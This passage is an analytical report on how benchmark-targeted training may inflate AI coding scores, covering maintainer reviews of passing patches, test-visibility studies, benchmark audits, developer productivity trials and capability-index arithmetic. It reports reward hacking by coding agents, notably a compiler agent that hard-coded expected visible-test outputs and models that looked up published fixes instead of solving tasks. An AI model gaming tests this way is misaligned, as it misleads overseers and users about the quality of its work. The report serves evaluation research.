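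One task was to write a function that slices text without splitting emoji. The agent's version passed all 26 tests and behaved like the human-written one. However, it was longer, didn't use a suitable function that the project already had, and came with inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems, and an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing patches. The original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours per task across the 18 tasks, so a patch that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR suggested that such repair work might help explain why developers in its 2025 trial were slower with AI.

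With its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition tries to build these standards into an automatic grader. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers from 36 projects wrote rules for each task, including "blockers". A patch that breaks a blocker scores zero. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the right warnings but used the new warning function only for the first line of a long message. This broke a blocker because a later change to that function would not have affected the other lines.

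Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has since scored 45.5% on version 2.0, which Cognition made harder. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that models can learn much of what maintainers want. Developers could also train models against rules like these, which might produce more mergeable code, or code that follows the written rules but neglects whatever the maintainers forgot to write down.

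### When the agent can see the tests

Agents on SWE-bench can't see the tests, but programmers often give a coding agent a set of tests to work towards. Zhao and colleagues studied this situation in May 2026 with 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for data files to an operating-system kernel. Each task in SpecBench has a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables and whether it can group rows, while a held-out test may require both in one query. The measure is

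gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the held-out ones. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the parts didn't share the information they needed. The widest gaps between the two scores were in the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although program size predicted the gap only roughly.

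"Reward hacking", Zhao and colleagues' term for the whole gap, is too broad, because a program that doesn't exploit the tests but has a few faults will also fail more often when a test combines features. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them will pass only 86% of the time. The researchers themselves found that deliberate exploits were rare.

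In the most extreme exploit, an agent that was supposed to build a C compiler stored the expected results of the visible tests in a table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program that selected between versions kept the fake one because its visible score was higher.

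This is the closest these studies come to showing how optimising for an incomplete grader can make the product worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether a full workload also ran faster. Between step 10 and step 100 of the search, the gap between success on the small tests and on the full workload grew from 26.4 to 57.8 points. But both experiments selected among programs without changing the model, so they support the inference about training only by analogy. Stronger models also had smaller gaps on SpecBench, which suggests that greater ability can offset some of the optimisation pressure.

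Adding tests doesn't reliably close the gap. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to nine, but the gap for the C compiler task rose by 25 points. They also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a respected set of tests from outside SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In most of the failures, it compiled programs with errors that it should have rejected. The outside tests contained only valid programs, so they couldn't have revealed this problem.

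### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for different reasons. Its post of February 2026 cites contamination and faulty tests, most of which were too strict. Of the 138 difficult tasks that OpenAI had engineers audit, 35.5% had tests that required details a correct fix didn't need, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. In a task from the mathematics project SymPy, for example, the description covers one fault, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

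Strict tests make scores too low, but they can also reward memorization. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter that the tests for one Django task required. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

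These strict tests also cast some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every failing patch. OpenAI found serious faults in about 16% of the whole benchmark, while METR found only one issue in 27. In an extreme case, the models would have written a working fix for all of those faulty tasks and the tests would have rejected every one. If maintainers would have accepted these fixes at the same adjusted rate of 58%, the merge rate would rise by about nine points and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 15. Strict tests are therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

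OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time, some of the faulty tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the code-editor company Cursor, reports that in many successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working it out.

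### Which causes the rejections can identify

A high test score can therefore overstate an agent's usefulness for several reasons, and METR's reviews can detect only some of them.

| Cause | Effect | What the maintainers' rejections reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow grader | Test score too high | What the tests missed, such as a remaining bug or poor style |
| Overly strict tests | Test score too low | Very little, since only 31 failing patches had a review |
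| Looking up the published fix | Test score too high | Nothing, since maintainers would probably accept a copied fix |
| No feedback or second attempt | Merge rate too low | Nothing, since no agent had a chance to revise its patch |
| Benchmark targeting | Test score too high as a guide to general ability | Nothing, since both graders judged the same tasks |

The reviews are good evidence that the tests are too narrow a grader, because the maintainers judged the same patches that the tests had accepted and gave reasons for their decisions. To measure the effect of missing feedback, METR would have to send the maintainers' comments back to the agents and have the revised patches reviewed.

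A model that has practised thousands of Python bug fixes may write more patches that maintainers would merge, as well as more that pass the tests. The adjusted merge rate of 34% therefore still includes any gain from targeting this type of task. It is a better estimate of how well the models fix bugs in these three projects, but not of how well they do other work.

A different comparison could show whether training against tests makes passing code worse. Maintainers could review passing patches from a model before and after SWE-bench-style training, without knowing which version wrote each one, and researchers could compare acceptance rates. The models in the Django study by Shibaev and colleagues are public, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only about 7% of SWE-bench Verified before such training, or about 35 tasks. Even if the trained version solved all of those tasks too, a difference of 20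 percentage points in acceptance could easily be due to chance. A developer with a stronger starting model could supply several hundred pairs of passing patches for the same issues.

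## What developer-productivity trials show

Productivity trials test whether AI saves programmers time by comparing how much they get done with and without it. A maintainer's review shows only whether a finished patch is good enough to merge. The best-known trial found that the tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower, but later evidence mostly points to gains. Because these results depend on the programmers as well as the models, it is hard to infer from them how much benchmark-targeted training has inflated a benchmark score.

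### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

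The programmers listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

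Fixing the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of trials that count lines of code or finished tasks. With AI, programmers may write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces, which raises the count even if they achieve no more. METR measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

On average, tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

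Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The table converts the estimates into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. People don't always overestimate its benefits, though. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier experiment on a small, well-defined task, where participants estimated a gain of about 35% but the actual gain was larger.

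### Why the programmers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex. The AI's output was often unreliable, and the models didn't have access to what the programmers knew but had never written down.

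Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Together, these took roughly 15 of the 119 minutes in the example. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it.

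In the trial, AI slowed programmers more on the kinds of tasks they had often done before. But one programmer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

The researchers also found evidence against some explanations for the slowdown. Programmers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. The programmers also mostly used leading models of the time, not weak ones. It is less clear whether they did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work, but those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

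These comparisons use small subsets of a small sample, and the researchers warn against relying on any one of them. The trial indicates that early-2025 AI tools probably slowed down this group of experts in their own projects, but it isn't evidence that AI slows down most programmers.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial had 57 participants, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new participants' projects were more varied, and some were small or recently started.

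| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) calls the data an "unreliable signal", mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from them. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

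The tasks that programmers did submit had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Programmers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. These errors could make AI look better or worse than it was.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks missing from its data would have shown larger benefits. It believes AI tools likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

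*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. It found an overall speedup of 6%, with 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% for the rest. The programmer with the largest estimated benefit was 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of the programmers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the ones that had benefited most, which raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a rough illustration. It is also not an upper limit, because the missing tasks may have benefited far more than any in the data. For example, AI would have cut the time for the withheld 20-hour tasks by 90%.

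Selection may have affected the first trial too. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant could believe that early-2025 tools had caused a slowdown, but found this much harder to believe about the models available a few months later.

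### What programmers report about themselves

A survey avoids the problem of asking people to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

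Speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's average speedup is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The academic may have gained little of value, since the website wasn't worth building before.

METR warns that the survey answers may be inaccurate. Participants in its first trial had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those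 who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey is better evidence of a rise in how productive programmers felt between 2025 and 2026 than of how much they actually gained.

### Studies that found gains

Larger studies have mostly found that AI increases the amount of code programmers produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of three randomised experiments on an early tool that suggests code as the user types. The other large studies are observational. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted AI at different times. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026)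 matched AI users on GitHub with similar programmers from a year earlier.

In the table, a commit is a saved set of code changes, a pull request is a larger set submitted for review, and a release is a version of the software made available to users.

| Study | AI tools | Sample | Outcome | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code suggestions | 4,867 programmers at three companies | Completed tasks | +26% |
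| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents | Tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers | Merged pull requests | +24% |
| Chen and Stratton | Agents | 718 companies | Pull requests | +23% |
| Chen and Stratton | Agents | 718 companies | Resolved issues | No significant change |
| Demirer and colleagues | Code suggestions and agents | Over 100,000 GitHub users | Commits | +180% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Code suggestions and agents | Over 100,000 GitHub users | Releases | +30% |

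These gains and METR's slowdown are still opposite results when expressed in the same units. Developers who take 19% longer on each task finish about 16% fewer tasks an hour, whereas Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in finished tasks. Their estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, but even the low end of the plausible range is a gain of about 6%.

Experience probably explains part of the difference. METR recruited experts in mature projects, while the larger studies include many people who knew less about the code they were changing. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active programmers, although the most active ones also gained substantially.

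The tools also changed. Demirer and colleagues estimate that code suggestions alone raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work independently brought it to 180%. *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* reports an experiment in which 20 experienced Copilot users completed 60% of tasks correctly with the OpenHands agent and 25% with Copilot. All Hands AI, one of the two organisations behind the experiment, makes OpenHands.

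The type of task also matters, though AI doesn't always speed up unfamiliar work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned a new Python library. PPC Land reports that the group with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for the group without AI. The AI group may therefore have needed more help with the library later.

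Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they count. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside the programmer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers asked for more revisions. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished issues. Finished software increased much less than code did because people still had to review, test and release the extra code.

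Higher output can also create more work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), development was faster in the first two months, but code complexity and warnings from automatic checks increased over time. A trial that stops when a task is finished would miss these increases.

No single figure describes the effect of AI on programmers because studies measure so many different outcomes. In their review of the research, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures, though a typical study used about five.

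### Why a slowdown doesn't reveal an inflated score

Becker and colleagues regard the slowdown in METR's trial as some evidence that AI is less capable in real work than benchmark results suggest. But the trial compared the same people working with and without AI, while the benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts how many tasks an agent solves alone.

A simple model shows how a capable agent can still slow someone down. Suppose the programmer always tries AI first and does the task by hand if the AI fails:

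expected time = c + (1 − s) × T

Here c is the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work, s is the AI's success rate, and T is the time the task takes by hand. AI saves time only if s is greater than c / T. The table uses invented numbers, with c at 20 minutes.

| Programmer | By hand | With AI that succeeds 50% of the time | With AI that succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the project well | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 29 minutes |
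| New to the project | 120 minutes | 80 minutes | 56 minutes |

An agent that succeeds on half of its tasks slows the expert down by 17% but cuts the newcomer's time by a third. A benchmark score of 50% could be accurate in both cases.

Suppose the agent scores 70% on a benchmark, but the expert takes 35 minutes with it instead of the expected 29. The score may be inflated, and the agent may succeed at only 50% of the expert's tasks. Or the agent may succeed 70% of the time, but the expert may spend 26 minutes instructing it and checking its work. A trial that records only the total time can't distinguish these explanations.

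Several differences between a benchmark and a programmer's day can have the same effect as an inflated score:

- **Project knowledge.** A benchmark task is supposed to contain everything the agent needs. In METR's trial, one programmer knew that a particular line had to stay for the sake of older data, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to pass on to the model.
- **Review time.** A benchmark's tests run automatically. In the trial, 75% of the programmers said they read every line of AI-written code.
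- **Unstated standards.** A project may expect documentation, new tests and a particular style, and METR's later reviews showed how often maintainers reject code that passes the tests.
- **Human habits.** Programmers may ask AI for help when they would be faster alone, or do nothing while they wait for it. Some in the trial said that taking part had led them to overuse AI.

Each of these would slow programmers down even if the model had never been trained on anything like the benchmark. Similarly, if review limits how much software a company can release, even a large, real improvement in code-writing will have little effect on releases.

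Trials provide some evidence against the extreme claim that recent benchmark gains are entirely inflation, since in that case newer models should not have made programmers any faster. METR estimated that programmers using AI took 119% of their unaided time in the first trial, and that the participants who returned for the second took 82%, a fall of 31%. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the plausible range is a fall of about 5% to 50%, and METR thinks the second trial understated the benefit. Some of the improvement may have come from better tools, more practice with AI, or differences between the ten who returned and the original 16, but it would be surprising if none of it came from the models. It is still unclear how much of the rise in benchmark scores was real, because nobody knows how many minutes saved should correspond to a point on SWE-bench.

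### A trial that could isolate inflation

A better trial would compare two models that have the same benchmark score but different training. An AI company could train two versions of one base model, one mainly on SWE-bench-style bug fixes and the other on a broad mix of software work that excludes them. It would save copies of both during training, then choose a pair with equal scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. It should then rerun the benchmark on both to confirm the match, since one of the scores could have been lucky.

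Programmers would then submit their own tasks, as in METR's trials, but the coin flip would decide which of the two models they used. Nobody would have to work without AI, so programmers would have much less reason to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks. The software would hide which model was running. Half the tasks would be Python bug fixes, and the rest would be work such as designing new features or using other languages. The programmers would record their active working time, and maintainers would review the finished code without knowing which model had helped.

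The result of interest is

extra time from inflation = (A / B on other work) / (A / B on bug fixes) − 1

where A is the average time with the model that practised bug fixes and B is the average time with the broadly trained model. If the two models are equally useful for bug fixes but A takes 10% longer on other work, the benchmark score has overstated A's general usefulness compared with B's. Dividing by the ratio for bug fixes removes differences that affect both kinds of work equally, such as one model being slower to respond. Project knowledge, review and human habits would affect both models too, so they would mostly cancel out. If the result were close to zero, practice on bug fixes would have transferred to other work about as well as the broad training did.

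This trial would need to be much larger than METR's. Judging by the width of METR's first confidence interval, a simple comparison of the two models on other work would need about 1,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in time. The programmers' pay alone would be about $390,000, at two hours a task and $150 an hour. Comparing both kinds of work, as in the formula, would take about 5,300 tasks.

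Giving everyone the same tasks could save researchers time and would prevent participants from withholding any. In a Stanford trial that ended in August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, employees of an Indian technology company worked on programming tasks in two blocks of three and a half hours. But participants don't have years of knowledge about the code in such tasks, so the results may not apply to experts working on their own projects.

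Outsiders could run a weaker version with two public models that score equally on a benchmark, provided one model's score falls much more than the other's when researchers alter the tasks. The models would also differ in size, style and earlier training, and some of those differences might matter more for new features than for bug fixes. Only a company that trains both models itself can rule out this problem.

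## How targeting affects estimates of the pace of progress

Benchmark targeting makes AI progress look faster than it is only if score inflation grows from one generation of models to the next. Forecasters who extrapolate from benchmark trends therefore need to know whether inflation has been growing, as well as how large it is.

### Constant and growing inflation

A score is the sum of what general capability alone would earn and score inflation, so their rates of change also add up:

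rise in score per year = rise from general capability + rise in score inflation

The table uses invented scores for the best model of each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability alone | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Score with constant inflation (8, 8, 8) | 48 | 58 | 68 | 10 |
| Score with growing inflation (4, 8, 12) | 44 | 58 | 72 | 14 |

Growing inflation makes progress look 40% faster than it is. Constant inflation doesn't change the apparent rate, but it can still mislead forecasters about when a capability will arrive. General capability alone would produce a score of 90 three years after 2026. A forecaster who extrapolates from the inflated scores would expect that level of capability after 2.2 years if inflation is constant and after 1.3 years if it is growing.

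A sudden change in training could make progress appear to accelerate by raising inflation. If inflation had been 4 points in 2024 and 2025 and then jumped to 12, the yearly rise in the score would have gone from 10 points to 18. Steady growth in inflation doesn't have this effect, because it adds the same 4 points every year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the same kind of tasks that most benchmarks contain. A real jump in ability and a sudden increase in practice on such tasks would therefore have raised scores at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

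Targeting has probably inflated newer models' benchmark scores more than older models' in at least one case. Newer models outscored older ones at equal compute, but this lead vanished when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model on the same task-relevant data. METR's study of maintainers provides weaker evidence. Merge rates grew more slowly than benchmark scores, but a grader that checks only part of what maintainers look for could cause that difference without any targeting.

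### Converting inflated points into compute

A point on a benchmark has no obvious meaning, so researchers often express progress in terms of training compute. Suppose a score rises by k points whenever a developer trains with ten times as much compute. Then b inflated points look like an increase in compute by a factor of

apparent factor = 10^(b / k)

If b is 5 and k is 10, the factor is about 3.2. A model whose score is inflated by five points would seem to have had 3.2 times as much compute as it did, or to have used its compute 3.2 times as efficiently. The table gives the factor for other values of b and k.

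| Inflated points (b) | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

Inflation is most misleading on benchmarks where extra compute adds few points. This also happens on any benchmark as scores approach 100%, because each further point becomes harder to gain. If scores follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve and k is 10 at a score of 50%, five inflated points have these effects:

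| True score | Inflated score | Apparent factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 3.2 |
| 70% | 75% | 4.2 |
| 85% | 90% | 14 |
| 90% | 95% | 74 |

Such factors affect estimates of how quickly AI software is improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a factor of 3.2 equals nearly eight months of software progress. If inflation accounted for a factor of 3.2 in one year's sixfold improvement, the true improvement would be about 1.9-fold. The real error is probably smaller, since the estimate draws on many benchmarks.

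### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks because a single one is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it, and strong ones soon all score near 100%. The researchers assumed that each model has one level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In the notation of Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, the score of model m on benchmark b is

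score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic curve, which converts any number into a score between 0 and 1.

With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. The researchers found the values that best fitted all the scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough. Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

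Averaging over many benchmarks largely removes the effect of targeting just one. Suppose a model is tested on 20 benchmarks, each with a slope of 1, and would score about 50% on all of them without targeting. If targeting inflates its score on one benchmark by 10 points, that benchmark alone would overstate the model's capability by about 0.41 units, but the estimate from all 20 rises by only about 0.02. In Ho and colleagues' data, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, so this error is equivalent to about 12 days of progress. Real benchmarks differ in slope, so the comparison is rough.

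If 12 of the 20 benchmarks test coding or mathematics, and practice adds ten points to each, the error grows to about 0.24 units, or nearly five months of progress. Testing the model on more coding benchmarks wouldn't help, because the same practice would raise those scores too. The fitting procedure can give steeper slopes to a few benchmarks that rise faster than the rest, which partly discounts them, but if most of the benchmarks rise together, it treats the shared rise as a gain in capability.

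Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise models for specific benchmarks without improving them generally. In tests on simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But a sudden industry-wide increase in training on coding and mathematics could produce the same signal.

The choice of benchmarks may already affect estimates of the pace of progress. Anthropic's version of the index differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

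### Does capability have a natural scale?

Lewis, writing in August 2026, objects to any statement about how much more capable one model is than another. Such statements need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but, Lewis argues, not by how much. For example, a person who gets six out of ten in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than one who gets four.

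The Epoch index doesn't solve this problem, because the sizes of its steps come from the logistic curve, which researchers chose by convention. Other curves can fit the scores equally well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor fault, since using another curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious fault is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models.

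Lewis also points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered progressively narrower ranges of ability, scores could keep rising at a steady pace. The index can separate slowing progress from narrowing benchmarks only by relying on the shared shape of the curves.

This objection also applies to the idea of constant inflation. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, inflating the score by five points adds 0.20 units to the index when the true score is 50%, but 0.46 units when it is 85%. Inflation that stays constant in points can therefore grow on the index, and nobody can say which scale is right.

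Converting score gains into compute partly avoids the problem of arbitrary score scales. To find the apparent factor, a researcher estimates how many times more compute a model without targeted training would need to reach the same score. This factor depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the score axis doesn't change it. A researcher can therefore say that targeted training was worth a threefold increase in compute on a given benchmark, but the claim that half of all AI progress is inflation has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

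### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress in hours instead of points, by the length of task that a model completes half the time (its time horizon). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

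chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

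If targeted training doubled every model's measured time horizon, the estimated doubling time would still be correct. Inflation that grew over time would make the estimate too short. For example, a doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. If one of these came from increased targeting, general capability would account for the other 2.3, and the true doubling time would be about 5.1 months.

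Other kinds of error also affect the estimated level of capability more than the rate of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

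An error changes the estimated pace of progress if it affects new models more than old ones. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons more than earlier models'. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress at different lengths either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look unusually fast while the best models' horizons were in that range. It doesn't explain the recent pace, because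 their horizons had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

### Could developers have gamed the earlier tasks?

METR's earlier set of tasks was an attractive target. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people in the industry share the chart, and quotes a forecasting group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic graders, so they closely resemble the environments in which developers train coding models.

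The set also contained few long tasks, so a small number of successes could shift the top of the chart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

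METR had some protection against cheating because it kept some tasks private and its staff reviewed attempts that might have exploited a grader. These measures can catch a model that cheats, but not one that was trained on thousands of similar tasks.

The formula for the chance of success gives a rough estimate of how much practice could lengthen a model's horizon. Suppose the model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, which makes β about 0.86. If practice raises success from 50% to 60% on tasks as long as the 50% horizon, and multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at other lengths, the horizon becomes 1.6 times as long. At the current rate of progress, an increase of that size takes about two and a half months.

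Explaining the whole acceleration would take much more targeted training. Cotra notes that time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If the long-run rate was 1.8 doublings a year, growing inflation would have to supply the other 1.5 of the recent 3.3. Targeted training would need to raise success on tasks at the model's time horizon from 50% to about 71%, then add an equally large gain every year. Models trained for SWE-bench have made gains of this size once. Repeating them every year on a partly private set of tasks would be much harder, so at least some of the acceleration is probably real.

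The new tasks are also evidence against simple gaming, since developers could not have trained on them before METR introduced them. But they are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so models may still benefit from training on similar tasks.

### Tasks that need judgement

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article about the tasks in METR's November update that had no automatic grader. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

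Benchmark targeting would produce this pattern of strong results on coding and weak results on decisions such as which line of research to pursue. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and clear signal of success, which is easy to get for code and hard to get for such decisions. But a model without this training might also find these decisions harder than coding, so weak results on them don't measure how much training has inflated the coding results.

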